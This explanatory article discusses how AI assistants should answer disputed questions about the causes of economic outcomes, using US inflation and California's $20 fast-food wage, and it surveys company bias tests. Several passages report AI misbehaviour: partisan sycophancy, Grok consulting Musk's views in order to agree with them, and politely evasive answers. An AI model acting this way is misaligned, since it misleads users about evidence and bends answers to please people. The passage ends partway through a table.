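# How AI assistants should answer contested questions about what caused economic outcomes

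## What is being asked when someone asks what caused an economic outcome

A contested causal question is a question about the cause of an economic outcome, such as a rise in prices or a loss of jobs, that informed people or political camps answer differently. People have long asked newspapers, politicians and economists such questions. They now also ask AI assistants, which are chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that run on large language models, and some phrase their questions in one political party's terms. People also disagree about how an assistant should answer, and most of the relevant research is American.

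Three users might ask about the rise in US prices that began in 2021 in different ways: "What caused the inflation?", "How did Biden's spending cause the inflation?" and "How did corporate greed cause the inflation?" All of them want to know why prices went up, but the second and third questions each contain a loaded premise, a disputed causal claim that is assumed in the question. Anyone who answers by listing the ways in which spending or greed pushes up prices accepts that premise without explaining how much of the inflation it accounts for. "Greed" is also hard to test because it is a motive. Economists can measure profit margins and check whether firms raised prices by more than their costs rose, but they can't measure what the managers wanted.

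A question can rest on a contested premise even when its wording is calm. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the company's test of about 500 questions, with five wordings for each of 100 topics, ranging from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". On the Mexican border, the charged wordings include "racist border militarization" on one side and a country "being invaded" on the other. A much calmer question in the set, about the biggest costs of an open border with Mexico, also assumes that the border is open, which many people would deny. OpenAI lets its models mirror a user's tone, but wants the reasoning, coverage and facts to stay the same whatever the slant of the question.

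### Four questions in one

However it is worded, the inflation question combines four questions: what happened, what caused it and by how much, who is responsible, and whether the policy was good. *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (Jordà, Liu, Nechio, and Rivera-Reyes 2022), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco paper, is a good example of how different these questions can be.

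Economists establish what happened by measuring it. In 2021, core inflation, which excludes food and energy, rose from below 2% to above 4% in the United States, and from around 1% to 2.5% on average in a sample of nine other rich countries. People can disagree about which price index to use, but Republicans and Democrats can agree on what the figures are.

The causal question is whether something raised or lowered the outcome, and by how much. Evidence can address this question, but only by providing an estimate. For example, Liu and Rivera-Reyes estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the unusually generous income support of the pandemic may have added about 3 percentage points to US inflation by the end of 2021.

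Attribution means assigning responsibility, whether credit or blame, to a person, party or policy. The 3 points don't measure Joe Biden's responsibility, because they cover both the CARES Act, which Donald Trump signed in March 2020, and the American Rescue Plan, which Biden signed a year later. Evidence can show who signed each law and what forecasters were warning of at the time. But how much blame a president should carry for a law that Congress passed, or for a result that few people foresaw, depends on a standard of responsibility that data can't provide.

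Someone may also be asking whether the spending was worth it. The San Francisco economists added that without it the economy might have fallen into outright deflation and slower growth, which would have been harder to manage. Readers who accept the 3 points can still disagree about whether avoiding that risk justified them. Evidence can help by describing the harm each course would have done, and to whom, but weighing those harms is a value judgement. Nakamura and Steinsson (2017), in *Identification in Macroeconomics*, quote Milton Friedman's Nobel lecture, in which he called knowing what a policy will do a prerequisite for judging whether it is desirable.

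News coverage easily confuses the four questions. According to the San Francisco paper, fiscal support "may have contributed" to the gap between US and foreign inflation. Fox Business headlined its story *Government spending to blame for inflation spike, San Francisco Fed study says*, which replaces a hedged estimate of cause with a finding of fault. The same story reported that the White House pointed to supply bottlenecks and other pandemic disruption, while Republicans pointed to the president's spending. The estimate doesn't require choosing between these explanations.

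### What would have happened otherwise

Someone who says that spending added 3 points to inflation is comparing actual inflation with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy or event in question. The Nobel Prize's *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), which explains that year's economics award, says that we never learn what a different choice would have brought. In this case, nobody can rerun 2021 without the cheques to see what inflation would have been.

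A simple before-and-after comparison is a poor way to identify a policy's effect, because governments choose policies in response to events. Nakamura and Steinsson give the example of 2008, when the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, cut interest rates hard as the economy headed into a severe downturn. Falling house prices and their effects on households and banks led to both the rate cuts and the fall in output, so comparing the two alone could wrongly suggest that cutting rates shrinks the economy. The Fed employs hundreds of economists so that its decisions respond to events, which makes the effect of the decisions very hard to separate from the effect of the events.

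Economists therefore try to estimate what would have happened otherwise, sometimes by comparing similar places. In the early 1990s New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not, and David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food employment on both sides of the border. They found that the increase had no effect on the number of employees.

Researchers can also study a sudden policy change that has little to do with local conditions. In April 1980 Fidel Castro unexpectedly let Cubans leave the country. About 125,000 went to the United States, many to Miami, whose labour force grew by around 7% within months. Card compared Miami with four other cities and found no fall in wages or rise in unemployment among its less educated residents.

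When neither kind of comparison is available, economists build a model, which is a set of equations describing how incomes, prices and expectations affect one another. They fit the equations to past data, then run the model again with the policy changed. The San Francisco estimate combines comparison with modelling. It uses countries with less generous support as a control group, fits a Phillips curve (an equation linking inflation to past inflation, expected inflation and how close the economy is to full capacity), and calculates the path US inflation would have taken if American support had been as moderate as in those countries. The 3 points therefore come from a comparison with a smaller programme, not with no relief at all.

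All of these have limits. A comparison between regions cancels out whatever affects every region alike, which may be what a national question is about. Nakamura and Steinsson explain that the effect of a stimulus also varies with how much slack the economy has, how the central bank reacts, how long people expect the policy to last and whether it came as a surprise. A model's results depend on its assumptions, though evidence can rule some models out. The US government randomly varied the timing of earlier rounds of stimulus cheques, which let researchers see that households spent roughly a quarter of the money on non-durable goods within three months. The simplest models, in which people spread a windfall over the rest of their lives, predict almost no spending in that time.

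### When two causes work together

Even if we knew every counterfactual, it could still be unclear how much of an outcome each cause produced. Suppose that in a hypothetical economy, extra demand alone would add 1 point of inflation and a supply shock alone would add 2. Together they add 5, because people with more money are bidding for goods that factories cannot make more of. This mechanism is fairly realistic, since Federal Reserve (2022) researchers found that pandemic stimulus raised purchases of goods with no noticeable effect on production. These figures alone don't settle how much of the 5 points demand caused.

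How we divide the 5 points between demand and the supply shock depends on which we count first. If we count demand first, we attribute 1 point to demand and 4 to the supply shock, but if we count the supply shock first, we attribute 3 to demand and 2 to the supply shock. There are other ways to divide the points.

| Way of counting | Demand | Supply | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each cause on its own | 1 | 2 | 3 |
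| Each cause removed from the full 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Demand first, then supply | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Supply first, then demand | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average of the two orders | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Every row follows from the same facts. Removing one cause at a time is the natural way to estimate how much lower inflation would have been without it. This method attributes 60% of the total to demand and 80% to supply. The shares sum to more than 100% because the part of inflation that needed both causes would vanish if either were absent, so it is counted twice. In epidemiology, *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* warns that the shares of a disease attributed to several exposures may also sum to more than 100%.

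A common remedy is to average each cause's contribution over all the orders, which economists call the Shapley value. For demand it gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, and for supply ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3. The number of orders grows fast as causes are added. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026), a study of the growth of services across 76 economies, applies the method to six components, which have 720 possible orders. The method is attractive because the shares always sum to the whole and no cause benefits from its place in the order. But it is a convention for dividing the total, and no experiment could show that demand "really" caused 2 points rather than 1 or 3.

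So two honest people can agree on every fact, yet one can report that demand caused 20% of the inflation and the other 60%, because they are answering different questions. A finance minister considering sending out cheques during a shortage needs the 3-point figure, while one who wants to know what cheques do in ordinary times needs the 1-point figure.

### Why informed people still disagree

Some disputes begin with the choice of data. Liu and Rivera-Reyes used the consumer price index because every country in their sample publishes one, although the Fed prefers a different index. They also measured demand by household income instead of unemployment because the pandemic had made the usual labour statistics less reliable.

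Method can matter far more. *Sign Restrictions and Supply-demand Decompositions of Inflation* (Read, 2026) examines a popular technique for splitting inflation between supply and demand. The technique assumes only that demand shocks move prices and quantities in the same direction and supply shocks move them in opposite directions, which few economists would dispute. At its peak in the second quarter of 2022, US inflation was 7.7 percentage points above the level implied by a forecast from the end of 2019. The technique showed only that supply accounted for somewhere between 0.2 and 7.3 of those points. An earlier paper by Domenico Giannone and Giorgio Primiceri, using the same model and data, had put supply's share at slightly less than half, but that estimate depends on a further assumption about how to choose among splits that fit the data equally well.

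This finding comes from one technique with very weak assumptions, so it doesn't show that the causes of inflation are unknowable. Even this technique can give a narrow range where prices and quantities have nearly always moved in opposite directions. For food that farms produce and consume themselves, Read could place supply's contribution in March 2022 between 23.9 and 25.1 points out of 28.4. Methods that use more information can narrow the range for the whole economy too, but their extra assumptions need defending.

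Economists often disagree only about the size of an effect. The San Francisco estimate of the effect of US fiscal support was about 3 points. The Federal Reserve researchers estimated about 2.5 in what they called a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Earlier San Francisco work by Regis Barnichon and colleagues implied a much smaller effect. All three estimates have the same sign, so "economists disagree about the stimulus" would be a misleading summary.

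The answer also depends on the time period. Those two larger estimates cover periods ending at the end of 2021 and in February 2022, before inflation peaked, and households do not spend all their extra income as soon as they receive it. A question about the peak or the whole episode therefore needs a different number.

Values should come in only after the factual questions, but in practice a person's politics often shapes what they expect the facts to be. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, use the minimum wage as their example. A market-oriented view predicts less hiring because labour costs more, while a view friendlier to government intervention predicts that employment will hold up. Of 10,490 causal findings from leading economics and finance journals, they identified 1,056, about one in ten, on which the two outlooks predicted different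 results. The count is approximate because language models sorted the findings by majority vote. Such questions are still factual even when the two camps disagree, and comparing New Jersey and Pennsylvania can help to answer whether a minimum wage reduces employment.

### How an answer can go wrong

Partisan sycophancy is changing the substance of an answer to match the politics the user states or seems to hold. An assistant would clearly be doing this if it blamed Biden's spending when a Republican asked and supply chains when a Democrat did, but not if it only chose examples familiar to each. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two triggers: an opinion the user voices and a label that only describes who the user is. When the model has only a label, it has to infer what such a person believes before it can match its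 answer to those beliefs. Both triggers, like a loaded premise, are user cues, which are anything in a prompt or conversation that signals the user's politics.

An assistant trying to avoid taking sides may create false balance by presenting two explanations as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested the effect of false balance using real votes on policy statements from what is now the Clark Center panel of leading academic economists. Some 400 Americans each saw the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain on one issue. Half the issues had a near-consensus. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules. When Koehler added one comment from each side, readers perceived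 less agreement on the high-consensus issues, even though they could see the percentages. The effect was modest, and it concerned what readers thought economists believed, not what readers believed themselves.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. If an assistant is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be correct. A weather forecaster can check a forecast the next day, but no one can observe what would have happened to an economy without the supposed cause. Researchers therefore usually have to mark causal answers against published estimates, which are themselves open to dispute.

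There are three main views of how an assistant should answer contested questions about what caused an economic outcome. One is that it should lay out the rival explanations fairly and leave the choice to the user. Another is that it should say what the evidence shows, even when it favours one side, and how sure anyone can be. A third is that it should fit the answer to the user, taking account of their politics and existing beliefs.

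## The view that assistants should lay out the competing explanations and not choose

The case for laying out the competing explanations without choosing starts from an AI assistant's reach. A columnist who blames the president for inflation reaches one newspaper's readers, and other columnists can answer in print, whereas an assistant gives its explanation to supporters of every party, in private conversations that nobody else can read or rebut. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, likewise says that Claude "is talking with a large number of people at once", so nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

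For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that politics, public policy and social issues came up in about 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app. On Election Day the share was about 10%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Requests for voting recommendations made up only about 0.01% of US conversations in the earlier analysis, and most people wanted information. But someone who would never ask an assistant how to vote may well ask why prices went up, and the answer bears on which party they blame.

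If assistants chose among disputed explanations, a handful of companies would also have a say in how the public assigns credit and blame. *AI's Political Architecture*, by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall in his Free Systems newsletter, argues that without better tools for measuring ideological bias, technology executives are left to decide the political direction of their models. Users can't check most causal estimates, so a Republican or a Democrat has to judge an assistant partly by whether it gives their side's explanation a fair hearing. People who decide it doesn't can switch to a chatbot built for their own side.

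Another argument for this view is that the evidence can be weak. For instance, the sign-restriction technique described earlier could barely narrow down supply's share of US inflation at its peak. An assistant that named a main cause on that evidence alone would express more confidence than the evidence justifies.

### Whether a slanted assistant changes minds

Reach matters only if people are influenced by what they read, and experiments suggest that they are. In an early experiment, Jillian Fisher and colleagues had about 300 American Democrats and Republicans discuss political topics with a chatbot made to be liberal, conservative or neutral (*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, 2024). Participants' opinions moved towards the chatbot's slant, even when their own party leaned the other way.

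Later experiments were larger. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around 10 points. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

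In all three studies the researchers told the models which side to take, so an ordinary assistant with an unintended lean would probably influence people less. None of the studies isolates the effect of a single claim about what caused an economic outcome, but they do show that the worry about reach has some basis.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic rightly wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. Under its constitution, Claude should by default "err on the side of providing balanced information" on political topics and generally not volunteer political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public don't. It should also prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Businesses that build on Claude can turn off the default of balance, for instance for a debate-practice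 tool.

In the same passage, Anthropic makes an exception for facts. Claude should "maintain factual accuracy and comprehensiveness" on politically sensitive topics, and should try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". The passage doesn't specify whose consensus counts, which matters for contested causal questions. Voters can be split on a question that economists regard as nearly settled, and an assistant would then list rival explanations only if it judged consensus by voters' views.

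OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of the February 2025 version, which include "Assume an objective point of view", "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" and "Do not lie". Under the first of these, OpenAI asks its models to describe the significant views fairly but to give them attention in proportion to the evidence, so that a fringe view doesn't look better supported than it is. Both companies ask for balance by default but limit it where the facts are clear, so neither has fully adopted the view that assistants should lay out the competing explanations and not choose.

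Anthropic also gives Claude standing instructions on politics. According to Fortune (2025), these tell it to avoid persuasive rhetoric and to be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a position so well that its holders would recognise it as their own. This is demanding for a causal question, because an assistant would have to explain the case that government spending drove inflation the way a conservative economist would, and the case for supply shocks the way that economist's opponents would.

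### How the companies measure even-handedness

Anthropic published its main test in November 2025, a week before a deadline for federal guidance under President Trump's executive order on AI neutrality. The test uses pairs of requests from opposing political sides. A pair on inflation might ask for one essay arguing that Democratic spending caused it and another arguing that Republican policies did. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the technical notes that accompany the test, explains that the company built the set by combining political topics with the kinds of task users bring. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* reports 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from formal essays to humour.

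The model under test answers both requests, and a second AI model grades the answers on three criteria: even-handedness, acknowledgement of counterarguments, and refusal. For even-handedness, the grader checks that both answers are equally detailed and engaged, rather than three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Because the grader scores each criterion separately, a model can write two completely one-sided essays and still count as even-handed, as long as it puts the same effort into each.

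Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%, Fortune reported. Because the grader was one of its own models, Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 grading 250 prompts. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked, so two graders can disagree about whether a polite evasion is fair even when they have written criteria.

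Scores have since risen, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had each scored 99%. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a machine-run news site, found no published grader or number of prompt pairs for that run. The site tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 mirrored pairs of its own, using a judge from outside Anthropic, and the models passed 34 to 36 of them. These results are consistent with a high score but can't confirm 99%, because a model with a true pass rate of about 90% could pass all 36 by luck. In repeated trials, the site found stronger signs of lopsided answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, for which it retested one pair.

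OpenAI's test, from October 2025, uses the roughly 500 neutral and charged questions described earlier rather than paired requests. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, escalating the user's political emotion, voicing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias.

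That last figure counts every reply, including those about recipes and homework. If politics made up the same share of ChatGPT's traffic as Anthropic found for Claude, the rate among political replies would be closer to 0.2%. That would still be very low, and hard to reconcile with what outsiders have found.

### What these tests miss

Neither company's test checks whether an explanation is right. Suppose one user asks a model to explain how pandemic relief payments raised inflation, another asks how they lowered it, and the model gives each a courteous answer with caveats. The two answers would score well for even-handedness, but the second would be wrong, because all the estimates in the previous section show the payments raising inflation. A model that answered the first user directly and told the second that the premise was probably wrong would serve both better, yet it could score lower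 for treating them differently. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes other researchers' finding that models that stick to the facts can look politically biased when the facts on a contested issue favour one side.

OpenAI's list of five faults has a similar gap. The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* points out that the company never defines "bias" and mostly measures behaviour, such as sounding opinionated or echoing a user's anger. An answer that calmly gives both sides but gets the size of an effect wrong by a factor of ten would show none of these faults.

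Accuracy is worth testing separately from balance, because a balanced answer can still contain factual errors. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Those questions weren't about economic causes.

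The paired design is also limited because it covers only two sides, left and right, and economic explanations don't always divide that way. If neither party has an interest in promoting some cause of a price rise, a model can leave that cause out of both answers without lowering its score.

### How people outside the companies judge the answers

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, with Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford, ran the largest study of how users see political slant in AI answers. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the responses. Participants compared anonymous answers in pairs, making 180,126 judgements in total. For 18 of the 30 questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. According to Polarization Research Lab's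 *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed on this and rated Google's models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

When the researchers then instructed the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant, particularly Republicans, who also became more interested in using the models. This is the best evidence that balanced answers increase trust across parties, though the gain in interest was modest and based only on what people said they would do.

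The instruction seems to have worked by making the models use more ambivalent language. That may be what fairness requires on a question such as whether to abolish the death penalty, but on a causal question it can make an answer less accurate by suggesting that the evidence is more evenly divided than it is. The researchers chose topics that depend mainly on values, so they doubted that users were mistaking plain facts for slant. We can't assume the same about questions of what caused inflation, where an answer may seem slanted because the evidence favors one explanation. The study also found language models poor at predicting whether people would see an answer as biased, which is a reason for caution about tests that rely on AI graders.

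In a simpler test in 2026, the *Washington Post* put political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The results below come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* and Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

| Model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
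|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 0% | 93% |

GPT-5.5 gave only one right-leaning answer, which made up 3% of its total, so the test must have had only about 30 questions. With a sample that small, differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.5 is far too wide to be due to chance. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning answers much more often than right-leaning ones.

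Mediaite called Grok one of the two most balanced models, and its left-leaning and right-leaning answers did nearly cancel out across the whole set. But it gave both sides in only 27% of its answers. Someone who asks a single question isn't helped by Grok leaning the other way on a different subject. Anyone who thinks an assistant should lay out the competing explanations would therefore judge the models by the last column.

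Claude's result seems inconsistent with Anthropic's scores of 94% and later 99%, but both the models and the tests differ. Anthropic uses pairs of prompts to request each side in turn and compares the effort in the responses, while the *Post* checked whether a single answer volunteered both sides. A model can argue any case very well on request and still give only one side when a user simply asks a question. People who want to know what caused something usually just ask, so the *Post*'s test is closer to their situation.

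Its weakness is that it treats the presence of both sides as the goal. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory, and this counted towards its balance score of 93%. The Decoder adds that the right-leaning position on some topics conflicts with scientific consensus, so a model could have raised its score by giving a worse answer.

Where the middle lies also depends on the country. A team led by Chalmers University of Technology had six models produce some 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish political issues, from nationalising schools to cutting taxes, and compared them with the parties' positions in the 2026 election. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models favoured no party and usually landed near the centre of Swedish politics. GPT stood out for its mostly neutral texts,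 and only Grok deviated much, on migration, crime and gender. The results aren't directly comparable with those of the American tests, which used different tasks and model versions. Still, an answer in the middle of Swedish opinion on taxes or public services could easily strike an American as left-wing. Someone has to decide whose range of opinion an assistant should balance, even though the evidence on what caused an outcome is the same in both countries.

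### False balance, and balance by weight

The main objection is that laying out rival explanations side by side misleads people when the evidence favours one of them. Koehler's experiment gives reason to take this seriously, because a comment from each side made a near-consensus among economists less clear to participants. The large number of people who use assistants is therefore an argument against the view as well as for it. If a slanted assistant could tilt the opinions of millions, one that habitually presents two sides could also persuade millions that economists are split when they aren't.

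An assistant may also decline to choose in order to avoid trouble. Anthropic's constitution calls this "epistemic cowardice", defined as giving "deliberately vague or non-committal answers" to avoid controversy or placate people, and treats it as a breach of honesty. The constitution also says Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. By that standard, an assistant that presented two explanations as equals when it had good reason to think one was much stronger would be misinforming the user.

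Defenders of balance can reply that it does not require equal space. Broadcasters have long used this idea. The BBC aims for balance, fairness and "due weight", according to a Seen and Unseen commentary on the corporation's impartiality. The Model Spec has a similar rule that attention should be in proportion to evidence. On the carbon-tax question from Koehler's study, an assistant balancing by weight would report that nearly all the economists thought the tax cheaper than fuel-economy rules, explain why, and then give the dissenters' reasoning in a sentence or two. The user would hear both arguments and learn how many economists held each.

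Weighting the explanations answers the objection, but it gives up much of what made the view attractive. The assistant has to judge the evidence for each explanation, and a user who distrusts that judgement will distrust the weights. Even with an unweighted list, the assistant has to decide whether "corporate greed" belongs among the causes of inflation, whether to restate it as a claim about profit margins, and which explanation comes first.

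When the evidence strongly favors one explanation, weighted balance is very close to stating what the evidence shows. The two approaches still differ when credible estimates support different explanations, because a list of explanations with their strengths and weaknesses may then be the most anyone can honestly offer. Not choosing is also easiest to defend when the user asks about blame rather than cause. An assistant can report who signed which relief law, but the user can judge as well as the assistant can how much responsibility each president bears.

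## The view that assistants should say what the evidence shows

In April 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20 an hour. The California Governor's Office (2026) announced that the state's wage increases had caused no job loss and had added about 6 cents to the price of a $4 hamburger. Redmond (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said that the law had eliminated 18,000 jobs and that its critics had been right. Both relied on studies by academic economists.

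An assistant that only lists these claims gives users no reason to change their minds. Democrats will probably keep believing the governor, and Republicans the Chamber. But the law's effect on the number of fast-food jobs has a definite size, which may be zero, and researchers can estimate it well enough to rule out many answers. Few people will learn what a control group is to settle this question. An assistant can read all the studies in a minute, and if it judges them well, which researchers have begun to test, it can give users an answer they could not easily have worked out alone.

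An assistant can say what the evidence shows without being certain. A doctor who is 70% sure of a diagnosis normally tells the patient so and mentions what else it might be. A voter in another state that is considering a similar law likewise needs to know the best estimate and how far to trust it.

### Who asks models for this

The US government now asks for something similar from the AI it buys. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual and analytical questions truthfully, putting scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity,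 equity and inclusion).

Asking what a law did to employment is asking for facts or analysis, so the truth-seeking principle covers it. But the order doesn't explain whose reading of the evidence counts as objective, and the only dogma it names is one that American conservatives oppose. It also forbids developers to encode partisan judgements "intentionally", but doesn't make clear what happens when a model picks up a partisan lean from its training data unintentionally.

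Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into instructions for agencies. The memorandum, which Russell Vought issued as director of the Office of Management and Budget, repeats the two principles but leaves out the mention of DEI. New contracts for language models must include these principles, and a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. Agencies may also ask for the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation), the results of bias tests that use paired prompts, and features that make a model cite its sources. The Department of Energy (2026) passed these rules on to its contracting staff in May 2026. The rules don't cover consumer chatbots, and the memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

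xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, makes the loudest claim to this view. Musk described its Grok 4.5 model as "maximally truth-seeking" compared with its competitors, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, describes an earlier campaign that promoted Grok as an assistant that doesn't equivocate.

The company's published instructions are more careful than its advertising. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to audit models for ideological bias, includes a version of the Grok 4 system prompt. If a user tries to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, the prompt lets Grok ignore the user's restriction and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint". So if someone demands a one-word answer on whether Biden caused the inflation, Grok can explain instead. The prompt also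 tells Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they are "well substantiated".

A copy of the prompt from 11 July 2025, which simonw (2025) posted on GitHub, adds a rule that for controversial questions that need a search, Grok should look for sources that represent all parties and assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Days later, xAI admitted that when Grok was asked what it thought, it had been looking up what Musk or the company had said in order to agree with them. Willison (2025) recorded the correction, which requires answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

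### Counting economists or weighing studies

To say what the evidence shows, an assistant can either report how economists' views are distributed, such as the share of the Clark Center panel that agreed with a statement, or weigh the studies and make its own estimate. xAI's phrase "independent analysis" suggests weighing the studies, while the executive order is compatible with either approach.

Reporting a poll of economists requires much less of the model. The user can look the poll up, and a percentage leaves little room for the model's own politics to affect the answer. Economists who vote on a statement can also draw on knowledge that recent papers may lack, such as which methods have failed before. But such polls are few, and they tend to cover whether a kind of policy does harm or good. Someone who wants to know how many jobs one law eliminated in one industry will seldom find a poll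 on that question.

The two methods can give different answers when new studies have come out since the last poll. A poll from before April 2024 could at most show what economists expected from California's law, and they would have had little comparable experience to go on. Altiorem's *Labor market effects of California's $20 fast-food minimum wage*, a summary of research by the economist Arindrajit Dube, puts the new minimum at about 77% of the state's median hourly wage. The earlier state increases Dube used for comparison ranged from 42% to 62% by the same measure.

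An assistant that weighs the studies itself may give too much weight to the newest one. In October 2025 Redmond treated a study from that July as proof that the law had reduced employment. Dube's paper, which found almost no effect, appeared in 2026, and the July study was then revised in response. An assistant that always followed the latest paper would have changed its answer twice. When there is both a poll and newer research, an assistant can report both with their dates and say which it relies on and why.

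### An answering procedure

An assistant that takes this view could build its answer in six steps.

1. Restate the question without its loaded premise. "Why did the $20 wage kill jobs?" and "How did California raise pay without losing a single job?" both become "How did the law change the number of jobs, compared with what would have happened without it?" One sentence is enough, as most users don't want a lecture on their wording.
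2. Give the direction. If the sign itself is in doubt, that is the answer to this step.
3. Give the size as a range, with the period it covers, and put it in units that people can picture.
4. State how confident the answer is and the reason. "Researchers disagree about which states to compare with California" tells the user far more than "the evidence is mixed".
5. Name the best evidence on the other side. This should be the study that a well-informed opponent would cite, which is rarely the one that's easiest to dismiss.
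6. Leave the value judgement to the user, and say what it is.

The order of an answer matters somewhat. An assistant that starts with dissent and caveats may never reach an estimate, and a user who stops reading after two sentences should still know the direction and size of the effect.

### What the $20 minimum wage did to jobs in California

The law, AB 1228, applies to chains with at least 60 locations nationwide. Average pay in the industry rose much less than the 25% increase in the minimum wage, partly because the official figures include independent restaurants, which the law doesn't cover. Pay rose by 10 to 12% at the largest employers and 1 to 2% at the smallest, according to Altiorem.

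The study behind the Chamber's claim is *Did California's Fast Food Minimum Wage Reduce Employment?*, by Clemens, Edwards and Meer. They used the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), an official count of jobs from employers' records, to compare fast food employment in California with that elsewhere in the United States from September 2023 to September 2024. According to *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, they estimated a fall of between 2.3% and 3.9%, and the loss came to about 18,000 jobs. A revision of the paper, *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), added a longer period and a second official source, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), which link the records of workers and employers.

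*Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) used the same two sources but compared California with 20 states where the federal minimum of $7.25 applies. It used both conventional and synthetic difference-in-differences. The conventional method subtracts the change in the other states from the change in California. The synthetic method first gives more weight to the states and earlier quarters that best match California's path before the law. Idaho received 61% of the weight and Utah 22%, with the rest going to Pennsylvania, Texas and Georgia.

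The governor's claim comes from a working paper by Michael Reich's centre at the University of California, Berkeley, which used private data. Fortune (2026) reports that the paper's pay data came from the job site Glassdoor and the payments company Square, and that it used mobile-phone locations to count workers entering restaurants.

| Study | Job data | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
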